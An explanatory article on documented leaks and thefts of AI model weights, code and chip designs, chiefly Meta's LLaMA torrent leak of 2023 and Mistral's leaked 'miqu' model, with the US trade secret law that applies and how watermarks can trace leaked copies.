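# Documented leaks and thefts of AI model weights and trade secrets

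## What can be taken from an AI developer, and what the taker gains

An AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models, such as the language models behind chatbots, and usually sells access to them. Much of what these companies own is information, and since 2022 some of it has reached people not authorised to have it. In March 2023 the files of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had given only to approved researchers, became publicly available to download. The same year, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging. A Google engineer copied documents about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued a former engineer, and also OpenAI, over what it alleges were its secrets. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published some of its own source code by mistake.

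Developers differ in how much they try to keep to themselves. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and lets other people use the model only through a service. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Under a restricted release, the developer gives the weights only to approved people, with a licence that forbids passing them on. Guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public, as the US research organisation RAND (2024) points out in its study of how to protect weights. RAND gives two reasons to guard the weights of other models: the developer's commercial interest, and the possibility that future models will matter to national security. People still disagree about how much protection weights need. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of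 the most capable models of its time had leaked beyond recall.

### Model weights

Whoever holds a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers keep them as files on servers, and any machine that answers customers' requests needs access to a copy. A simple product gives the size of the file:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number. Developers often store each one in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 65 billion parameters takes up 130 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. At one byte per parameter the same model needs 65 GB, and at half a byte 32.5 GB, which fits in the memory of a single professional graphics card.

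RAND put the size of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the best of their day, in the range of terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, one terabyte holds 500 billion parameters. RAND counts this size as an advantage for the defender, because a large transfer is easier to notice or block. The advantage is modest, since a connection of one gigabit per second can copy 130 GB in about 17 minutes and a full terabyte in a little over two hours. Size therefore protects a file only if somebody is watching the traffic or has limited it.

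Someone who takes a model's weights can use the model right away without paying to train it. The 2024 study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Besides computing power, the holder needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. The holder can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes. The stolen copy does not include improvements the developer makes after the theft.

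### Source code

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. An AI developer has research code, which prepares data and trains and runs models, and code for customer products, such as an app or a coding assistant. Developers normally keep both in shared repositories, with copies on engineers' machines.

Code takes up far less space than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier work on weights, says a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines. Fifty thousand lines of 40 characters each take up about two megabytes, which fits in a small email attachment and would not be detected by a monitor that looks for large transfers.

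Code is valuable to the taker because it can show a competent reader how the developer solved particular problems, what it plans to release, and where its software has weaknesses that an attacker could use. Code alone does not give the taker a model. Someone with a rival's training code still needs the data, chips and engineers to run it, and product code without the model behind it is just an interface that sends requests to the developer's service.

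### Chip and data-centre designs

Large models train on thousands of chips at once, and some companies design part of that machinery themselves. The best public description of such secrets comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer mentioned above. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026) lists the architecture of Google's own Tensor Processing Units (chips built for AI work), its systems of graphics processors, the software through which the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. Ding had moved more than two thousand pages of this material, an unremarkable amount of data, from Google's network to a personal cloud account.

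These designs matter because computing power limits what anyone can train. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google wanted its own chips partly for an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and partly to depend less on Nvidia. But of the four kinds of asset, designs are the furthest from immediate use. The taker still has to buy chips or have them made, build a data centre, and write or adapt a great deal of software. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the evidence at his trial, but a pitch is poor evidence of how much the documents would have helped him.

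### Algorithmic insights

An algorithmic insight is know-how about training or running models better. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these insights by when they apply. Some concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to clean data. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model based on people's judgements of its answers. A third group makes a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use.

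The same insight, such as a training recipe, may exist in code, in an internal document and in the memories of several researchers, so a thief can copy the code, steal the document or get a researcher to talk. Insights range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines, and the short ones are the hardest to guard. Experts at a workshop that the RAND team held in May 2025 thought that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. This is opinion rather than a record of incidents, but it is consistent with how short some of the ideas are when written down. The risk grows with the number of people who need to know an insight to do their jobs. Outsiders can also infer some insights from how a released model behaves, without any leak.

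A company that obtains a rival's better methods can make up for having fewer chips, because better methods reduce the computing power a model needs. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. The RAND team cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The study credits DeepSeek's own innovations as well as training on the outputs of other models, so the example is better evidence for the value of good methods than for the value of theft. The budget comparison is also doubtful, because DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts have put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

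Whether weights or insights are more valuable depends on who takes them. The 2024 study called weights the crown jewels because they combine the results of the data, the computing power and the research in one file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are in some respects worth more than any single model, since the taker can apply them to every model it trains afterwards. They write that a rival that learned of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have gained no model to run, but could have made each of its later models markedly more usable. Only a taker with the chips, data and staff to train large models can use an insight this way. A small group without them would gain far more from a weights file, though it might sell an insight to someone better equipped. A set of weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce it.

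### How material gets out

These incidents differ in who acts and in what the developer can do afterwards, though people call almost any of them a "leak".

In a leak, someone who received the material with permission passes it on to people who are not authorised to have it, often to the public and often for no personal gain. In a theft by intrusion, an outsider breaks into the systems of the developer or of a company that works for it. In a theft by an insider, an employee, contractor or customer misuses their access to copy material for their own use or someone else's benefit. Leaks and insider thefts can overlap, since a researcher who posts restricted weights online has also misused access. The practical difference is that leaked material tends to become public, while a thief has every reason to limit who gets it.

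In an accidental publication, the developer itself releases a file it meant to keep private, typically through a mistake made while packaging software or configuring a website, and outsiders find it.

Someone who gains unauthorised access to a running model can send it requests, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can close the access once it notices, which it cannot do with a copied file. Until then, the user has the model's abilities, subject to any limits and monitoring the service still applies.

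Distillation means training one model on another's answers to imitate it. It differs from stealing a model's weights because no one takes a file. US agencies accused six China-based firms of distillation on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### The law in the United States

Most of the court cases are American and involve trade secret law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Weights, code, chip designs and research know-how can all qualify. Because the owner must take reasonable measures, an accused engineer can argue that the employer never properly protected the files. Open weights cannot qualify because they are not secret, and a file that has spread across the internet may become hard to defend as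 a trade secret.

Taking a trade secret can be either of two federal crimes. One is theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832). Doyle (2014) explained in *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, that the information must relate to a product in interstate or foreign commerce, and the thief must be aware that the act will injure the owner to the benefit of someone else. The beneficiary can be anyone other than the owner, including a rival company or the thief's own start-up.

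Economic espionage, under 18 U.S.C. 1831, is harder to prove because prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. A benefit to a private foreign company is not enough. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on this additional requirement but left the theft counts standing, as Reuters reported.

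The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* (2025) lists the maximum penalties for an individual, which apply to each count separately.

| Crime | Maximum prison term per count | Maximum fine per count |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | 15 years | $5,000,000 |

Actual sentences can fall far below these figures, because judges also weigh federal sentencing guidelines and the circumstances of the case. Ding received 12 months less one day for seven counts of theft, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026).

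Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor, as xAI did. The owner can ask for damages and for an injunction, an order that forbids the defendant to use or disclose the material. It has to show only that its account is more likely true than not, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

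Indictments and civil complaints contain allegations, which the other side may dispute and sometimes fail. A verdict or judgment is a finding, though a judge can overturn a verdict, as happened in the Ding case. Trade secret suits work only against people whom a court can identify and reach. Developers have instead responded to copies on public websites with takedown notices, which formally demand, usually under copyright law, that a site remove the material.

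## Meta's LLaMA, March 2023: from approved researchers to a public torrent

On 24 February 2023 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI), a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to people it had approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone put the files on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

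### The terms of access

In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta presented the models as a help to researchers who lacked the computing power to study large systems. The paper *LLaMA* reported that the 13-billion-parameter model did better on most benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times its size, and could run on a single graphics processor. It described the largest model as competitive with the best of the day. All four were base models, which continue a text they are given. Meta had not trained them to follow instructions or hold a conversation, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT.

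Meta openly published the code for running LLaMA but decided on access to the weights case by case. Through an online form, it accepted applications from academic researchers, people affiliated with organisations in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, successful applicants received a download link by email and pasted it into a short script that fetched the files. After that, the only safeguard against redistribution was the recipient's promise to keep to the licence.

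### The first days of March

CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the leak to Friday 3 March, when a link to the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link was for a torrent, a method of file sharing in which people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. Anyone who finishes downloading can become a source for others, so no single host can withdraw the files. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that a user called "llamanon" posted the link on Thursday evening, with only the smallest and largest models. Both dates are less than eight days after the announcement.

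By 4 March a Twitter user named David Rose had finished the download and loaded the smallest model using about 22 GB of graphics memory, according to a post that gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, left the most detailed first-hand account of how the files spread. He published the transcript of an interview he gave to The Verge on 6 March on the code-hosting site GitHub, where he posts as shawwn. Presser had started the torrent and found that it would take more than 16 hours. Among the files that had already arrived, he found Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. The link fetched the models directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second, and within about half an hour Presser could start experimenting. He then explained on Twitter how to do the same.

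Meta closed the link within about two hours. Presser noted the closure on his download page, shawwn's *llama-dl*, at 2:43 a.m. Central time, apparently on 5 March. At 3:58 a.m. he announced a replacement copy of all four models on R2, Cloudflare's storage service. Most storage providers charge per gigabyte downloaded, so sharing a popular model could cost a private person thousands of dollars, but Cloudflare charged nothing for downloads from R2. The full set was about 235 GB, consistent with two bytes for each of the models' combined 118 billion parameters.

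Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview. He assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models but gave no download count. He conceded on the page that knowingly using someone else's private link might be illegal. He thought Meta was unlikely to pursue anyone because doing so would damage its standing among researchers.

Many early users thought the models were poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which determine how the program picks each next word. He added a penalty for repetition, adjusted the other settings, and pointed users to the improved version on 7 March. With these changes he judged the largest model to be close to GPT-3, based on informal use rather than a formal test. The weights were complete, but most people did not know how to get good results from them. In a comment on shawwn's page on 5 March, one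 user reported having done so on a single graphics card, rented at $1.50 an hour, by quantising the largest model to one byte per parameter.

During those days, someone sent a mocking pull request (a proposal to change a repository's files) to Meta's own LLaMA repository, asking Meta to add a link to the unofficial torrent.

Presser thought the leaker was an approved recipient, not a Meta employee. He expected Meta to be able to identify the person by comparing the link in the torrent with its list of the links it had sent out. Tech Newsday gave only the leaker's 4chan user name.

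Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that by 8 March Meta had also said it would continue its open research.

### The takedown notices

While Meta defended its policy in public, it was asking websites to remove the files. In the first days after the leak, Clement Delangue, chief executive of the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, posted a message from GitHub's staff saying that Meta had asked GitHub to take down a user's LLaMA repository for copyright infringement. The repository went offline. Delangue warned people not to upload the weights.

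On 20 March, Meta (2023), through its contractor OpSec Online, sent GitHub a notice against Presser's *llama-dl*. The contractor had looked at a sample of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other GitHub users, and wrote that it believed all or most of them infringed as much as the original did. GitHub has a rule for such claims when they concern more than 100 repositories, so it applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also asked GitHub to take action against the account holder.

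The effect was smaller than the number suggests. Presser's repository held instructions and a script. The weights were on Cloudflare's servers and in the torrent, and the notice covered neither. It also came fifteen days after he put up his copy. People who already had the files kept them, and others could still use the torrent. A copy of Presser's page was still online on another code server a year later. On Hugging Face, a converted version of the smallest model, Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, was still available in November 2024, along with a link to a torrent of all four sizes. The notices probably made casual users and hosting companies more careful, but the weights remained available.

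Meta relied on copyright in its notice and made no trade secret claim. Whether copyright protects model weights is debatable, because a training program rather than a human author produces them. GitHub did not have to settle that question before acting, since websites commonly remove material after a notice without waiting for a court.

### What people built in the following weeks

Simon Willison, a programmer, documented much of what happened next as it happened. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), he compared the leak with the August 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights anyone could download. He added events from the following days to that post and to a second one, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

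| Date (2023) | Project | What its makers did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp | Georgi Gerganov released a program that runs LLaMA on a MacBook |
| 12 March | Raspberry Pi test | Artem Andreenko ran the 7-billion model on a small hobby computer with 4 GB of memory, at about 10 seconds per token |
| 12 March | Dalai | A developer called cocktailpeanut released a simple installer for running LLaMA at home |
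| 13 March | Pixel 6 test | Anish Thite ran LLaMA on a phone, at 26 seconds per token |
| 13 March | Alpaca | A Stanford team trained the 7-billion model to follow instructions |
| By 16 March | Copy of Alpaca | The company Replicate repeated Stanford's training and published a guide |
| 30 March | Vicuna | A team from several universities trained the 13-billion model to chat |

Gerganov's program let people run LLaMA without specialist hardware. It stored each parameter in 4 bits, which cut the 7-billion-parameter model from about 14 GB to 4 GB and the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 GB. Willison had the smaller model running on his laptop the same night and the larger one the next morning. GPT-3 would have needed several processors that sold for $8,000 or more each, so he could not have run even a leaked copy at home.

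*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained LLaMA to follow instructions. The team started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA model on these pairs, a form of distillation, for three hours on eight graphics processors, which cost less than $100. In a blind comparison judged by the project's five student authors, the new model won 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The team acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity.

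Stanford limited Alpaca to academic use, citing LLaMA's non-commercial licence, OpenAI's ban on using its outputs to build competing models, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. The team withheld the weights while it asked Meta for guidance, but it published the training data and recipe. Within three days Willison was linking to Replicate's instructions for reproducing the model. Stanford later closed its public demo because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

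Vicuna followed at the end of the month. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes training LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a public website, at a cost of around $300. LMSYS had GPT-4 score several chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics, and Vicuna was weak at mathematics and reasoning.

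### Google's leaked memo

This burst of work caused some alarm at Google. On 4 May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), which reproduced an internal memo by a Google researcher that an anonymous person had shared on a public chat server. The memo was also a leak, but of internal discussion rather than files. SemiAnalysis said that it had verified the memo, and stressed that it was one employee's opinion, which the newsletter did not share.

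The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead over the people working on open models. In his account, those people got their first really capable model when LLaMA leaked, and within weeks they had added instruction training, quantisation and much else. They could do this because of low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional numbers instead of changing all of a model's parameters. This costs about $100 and takes less than a day. Others can then build on the result, so small improvements add up, while a company that trains a giant new model from scratch discards them. He expected that customers would not pay for a restricted model if a free one of similar quality existed. Secrecy was little help, he argued, because Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

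He thought Meta had come out ahead. Outsiders were improving a model built on Meta's architecture, and nothing prevented Meta from using their work in its products. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its smaller models.

The researcher had little evidence for his claim that open models had nearly caught up. Besides Vicuna's score, he relied on preference tests. In one, users liked Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley, at least as much as ChatGPT more than half the time. In another, users preferred Open Assistant's model to ChatGPT 48.3 per cent of the time. People comparing short chat answers may not notice a gap in harder work such as programming. His dates are also unreliable. He put the fast laptop version of LLaMA on 18 March, eight days after Gerganov's first release, and Vicuna on 19 March, eleven days before its makers announced it. The memo is good evidence of how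 one insider at a leading developer saw the leak, but weaker evidence of the open models' quality.

### How much of this the leak caused

The Google researcher wrote that much of the new work was built on leaked weights. This was true of only some projects, since Meta had also given many people authorized access to LLaMA.

Alpaca belongs with the licensed projects. VentureBeat reported that Stanford had licensed access, and the team behaved accordingly when it accepted the licence's limits and consulted Meta about the weights. The Vicuna team did not explain in its announcement how it had obtained LLaMA, but it consisted of university researchers, the very people for whom Meta had designed the programme. It also found a way to publish its work without publishing Meta's. As the instructions for LMSYS's *FastChat* put it, the team released only "delta weights", to comply with the licence. These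 are the differences between the two models:

Vicuna weights = LLaMA weights + delta

LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned users that the Vicuna delta is useless on its own. Without the leak, only people Meta had approved could have used Vicuna. After the leak, anyone could add the delta to a downloaded copy of LLaMA and use the licensed researchers' work.

llama.cpp is harder to place. Gerganov published a program, and someone with licensed weights could have written and used the same code. The project did not officially send people to the torrent either. On 5 April Justine (2023), who had written a faster way for it to load models, told new users to request access from Meta. Still, Meta was approving researchers one at a time, and the sudden crowd of hobbyists with laptops, phones and Raspberry Pis is hard to explain without copies that needed no approval. Willison linked to the pull request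 with the torrent in his first post and took it for granted that thousands of people were now experimenting.

Presser's copy and the converted versions on Hugging Face clearly depended on the leak, as did most use of them outside research institutions.

Other open models were coming regardless of the leak. The Google memo's timeline includes a set of models the company Cerebras trained from scratch in late March, without LLaMA, and Open Assistant showed that its data also worked on another open model, Pythia. But Presser, who helped start the open-model group EleutherAI, said that the largest public language model before LLaMA had 20 billion parameters. The leak therefore seems to have given the public a much stronger model some months early, while adding rather little to what approved researchers could do.

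### Extremist chatbots on 4chan

The most specific claim of harm came from *'RedPilled AI'* (Siegel, 2023), a study for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) of what 4chan users did with the model after the leak. Siegel found guides to installing LLaMA, users who said they had learned to customise it, and screenshots in which altered versions repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Some users made characters that embodied racist or political stereotypes, including a caricature of a young left-wing activist. Others made bots that wrote violent sexual stories. He noted that this took people he presumed to be amateurs about two weeks, and warned that others could adapt future models just as quickly.

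His posts and screenshots show that people made such bots, but he did not count their users and had no data on whether anyone's views or behaviour changed after a conversation. Some of the bots ran on Character.AI, a commercial service unconnected to the leak, and he did not consistently separate these from the LLaMA bots. He also did not know what further training, if any, users had given the models. A base model continues whatever text it gets, so a hateful prompt can be enough to produce a hateful answer without further training.

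Two of his technical claims are wrong or doubtful. He wrote that users had got around several of LLaMA's built-in safety features, but Meta had not given the model the conversational training that developers usually use to teach chatbots to refuse requests. He also wrote that a model becomes better at producing such material the more people use it, but a downloaded model stays the same until somebody trains it further.

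Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, put the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the chat platform Discord under the nickname BasedGPT, and users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had obtained his copy legitimately, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If that is true, at least one project of the kind critics blamed on the leak came from someone Meta had approved.

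### The dispute over openness

Critics worried most that nobody could undo the release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely available model raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability in one. He feared a race towards ever wider distribution. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the leak had produced the worst combination, because most of the public still lacked real access to LLaMA while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

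*Runaway LLaMA* began from nearly the same observation but reached the opposite conclusion. It argued that bad actors would use the leaked files while conscientious researchers kept to the rules, so restrictions mainly held back people who did useful work. Presser argued that doing harm with a language model took talent, dedication and time, which malicious people tend to lack. He recalled that people had given similar warnings in 2019 about GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, and that no large-scale harm had followed. But he accepted that models might become dangerous within ten years. Willison's view was somewhere in between. He thought the technology too important for a few companies to control, but he listed spam, romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation as real dangers now that nobody could supervise how people used a model on a private computer.

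Much of the disagreement was about how much people who want to do harm are limited by ability rather than by access to models. In spring 2023 neither side had measurements of this. The example of GPT-2 supported Presser's view for models of that strength, but it could not show what would happen with stronger ones, which were Clark's main worry.

On 6 June 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the release. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies now that anyone could get the model (U.S. Senate, 2023). They considered Meta's vetting and safeguards minimal, given that the full model was online within days (Office of Senator Josh Hawley,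 *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023).

The senators listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment among the possible abuses. HeySoCal's *Senators voice concerns over Meta's AI language model LLaMA* reported that they cited LLaMA-written Tinder profiles as an abuse that had already happened. According to OODA Loop, they acknowledged the benefits of open-source software but thought Meta had done the public a disservice by not considering the foreseeable consequences more thoroughly. In the U.S. Senate letter, they also objected that bad actors would always have access to open models.

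The senators' point about vetting was fair, since a process that relied on recipients' good faith had failed within about a week. Their examples were less persuasive, because people could also write fake dating profiles with commercial chatbots. The letter came while Congress was considering new rules for AI, as VentureBeat reported, and supporters of open models feared that the senators would treat open release itself as the offence. The letter asked questions and carried no penalty. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science.

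### The release of Llama 2

Within weeks of the letter, Meta dropped most of the limits it had placed on the first model. It released *Llama 2* on 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the 4chan post, and was handling download problems in the code repository that same day. Meta offered the weights to individuals, researchers and businesses of all sizes, in versions from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Users still had to accept a licence and request a download, and Meta later told them that each link would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. The leaker's link to the first LLaMA had still worked at least a day after the torrent appeared.

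It is unclear whether the leak pushed Meta towards this decision. The company had called the original release a contribution to open science, so it may already have been moving in that direction. Outsiders had also spent several months improving its model at no cost to Meta, an advantage the Google researcher had pointed out in his memo. The Llama 2 licence let companies build products with the model, which the first LLaMA's licence had not allowed.

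## Other leaked weights, 2022 to 2024: NovelAI, Stability AI, Mistral and Llama 3.1

Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, published some of its models for anyone to download and charged for access to others. In January 2024, one of its unpublished models, made by retraining Llama 2, appeared on the internet. A customer's employee leaked it. As with the first LLaMA, the leak came from someone to whom the developer had given the files.

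### A model called "miqu"

According to VentureBeat, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face around 28 January. The same day, an anonymous person, possibly Miqu Dev, posted a link to it on 4chan.

miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, offered three files, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. All three were quantised copies of one model, in the format that llama.cpp reads. The model has 69 billion parameters, so at the usual two bytes each it would take up 138 GB. The largest file works out at about 5.7 bits per parameter, and the smallest at about 3. A connection of one gigabit per second can copy the largest in under seven minutes.

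The files were therefore easy to pass on and fairly easy to run. One user reported running short queries in under a minute, without a graphics card, on a rented server that cost $30 a month. But nobody outside Mistral had the more precise original, which would have been a better starting point for further training.

### How users identified it

The uploader, miqudev, gave the first clue to the model's origin by listing its prompt format as "Mistral" on the original page, *miqu 70b*. Developers train a chat model with particular markers around each question and answer, and the model tends to do worse with another developer's markers. The name was another hint, and Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

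Users then gave the same prompts to miqu and to Mistral Medium, a closed-weight model that Mistral sold through its service. The answers were similar, though some users thought miqu was weaker on harder tasks. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most early tests, and beat Mistral Medium in some. It came close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding.

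None of this proved where the model came from. Anyone can train a model to use Mistral's markers, and a model distilled from Mistral Medium would also give similar answers. Some people accepted that the files were Mistral's but suspected a publicity stunt, because the company had released Mixtral by posting only a torrent link.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy of an old model. Slashdot dates his post to 31 January. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, so it could start working with a few customers quickly. The main training run ended on the day Mistral released its first open model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023. The customer therefore had the finished model for at most four months before the copy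 became public, but Mensch did not say when the customer received it.

His account is the only direct evidence of how the model leaked. Mistral had an interest in presenting the model as old and the leak as harmless, but he also made the less flattering admission that one of the company's early commercial models had begun as a Meta model. Dataconomy (2024) and other outlets repeated his explanation without independent confirmation.

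### What a watermark can add

A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognise its own model. A developer that puts a different pattern into each customer's copy can also tell whose copy leaked. Mensch did not describe Mistral's watermark or say that it had led the company to the customer.

The marks can be in the weights themselves. Suppose that a developer secretly picks 10,000 parameters and moves each one slightly up or down, following a random pattern that it has assigned to one customer. When a copy turns up, the developer compares those parameters with its unmarked original. The pattern of any other customer will agree with the copy in about half the places by chance:

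expected matches = 10,000 × ½ = 5,000

standard deviation = √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50

Among a thousand customers, it is very unlikely that any wrong pattern would reach 5,200 matches out of 10,000. If the right pattern still had 6,000 matches after people had altered the file, it would be 20 standard deviations above chance. A weak mark spread over many parameters can therefore survive considerable damage, and changing 10,000 of 69 billion parameters can leave the model's answers unaffected.

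Quantisation is a problem for this method because it rounds each parameter to one of a few values, which can erase a very small change. In the Hugging Face discussion of the leak, *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to remove the watermark. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners an already quantised copy, which fits Mensch's wording. A developer can mark a quantised file by moving parameters to the next permitted value up or down. Converting the file back to 16 bits then keeps the mark almost intact. Quantising it again to fewer bits does more damage, and someone may have made the two smaller miqu files this way.

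Watermarks have other limits. Two customers can compare their copies to find where they differ. A match points to a customer, but it cannot show who copied the file, or whether the customer leaked the model or had it stolen. The developer must also have marked the copies before handing them out.

Even so, a watermark is better evidence than the personal download link in the LLaMA torrent, which a more careful leaker would have left out. A watermark is part of the weights themselves, so a leaker who does not know where it is cannot simply delete it. The main benefit is probably deterrence, since a customer who knows its copy is traceable has a reason to control who can access it.

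### Why Mistral asked for attribution

Mensch did not ask Hugging Face to remove miqu, but used the site's ordinary editing tool to propose a change to the model's page, under the heading "Might consider attribution". Hugging Face's *miqu 70b* shows that his version put "Leaked from" above a large picture made of text characters, apparently the letter M. The uploader, miqudev, accepted the edit and still had all three files on the site about a year later.

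He gave no reason for leaving the files up, but the circumstances suggest several. By Mistral's own account, the model was out of date. Copies were already circulating on 4chan and elsewhere, so a takedown notice for one page would not have stopped the model from spreading. Much of Mistral's reputation came from giving models away, and the people downloading miqu had praised the company for that.

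Legal action would also have been awkward for Mistral. Mensch wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which would have weakened a trade secret claim. A copyright notice would have raised the question of who, if anyone, held rights in weights that Mistral had derived from Meta's. Mistral may not have considered any of this, and Mensch may simply have been joking.

Most of the users who replied were delighted. Many asked him to publish the 16-bit original, arguing that people had already converted the leaked copy back to 16 bits several times. Others pointed out that this does not restore the precision lost in rounding. One angry user called miqu a stolen, unfinished product and said most companies would have responded with takedown notices and perhaps a lawsuit. The exchange left users unsure what they could legally do with the model, since no licence covered it.

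Users built on the model anyway. One, called 152334H, converted the largest file to 16 bits so that standard training tools could handle it. Featherless AI, which hosts the conversion, lists its scores on the page *miqu-1-70b-sf* as 75.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 67.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another user stacked three overlapping blocks of this version's layers to make a model with 103 billion parameters and 120 layers, up from 80. On that model's Hugging Face page, the user credits Mistral as the source of the unreleased original and urges readers to use the company's newer official models.

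The leak did no visible damage to Mistral's business. In March 2025 Mensch told Fortune (2025) that revenue had grown 25-fold over the past year, and Mistral had gone from a few dozen employees to 200. He would not give current or starting sales, so the multiple may reflect a very small base. The growth figure also doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of new products. But Mistral's customers paid for a service with support, tools and current models, and an old quantised file replaced little of that.

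### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and making pictures, owned by the US company Anlatan. On 3 October 2022 it launched an image generator called NovelAI Diffusion, an adapted version of Stable Diffusion that Anlatan had trained largely on anime-style pictures. On 6 October the company announced on Twitter that someone had broken into its GitHub repository and that source code had leaked. It did not explain how or when the intruder got in.

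The intruder also took the weights, as Anlatan's later takedown notices confirm. A Hugging Face post, *anything-v3.0 DMCA*, reproduces two notices that the company sent to Google on 12 November. They concern Google Colab notebooks (documents containing runnable code) that people were using to distribute leaked NovelAI checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). Hugging Face's own list, *takedown-notices*, has an entry for NovelAI dated 22 November.

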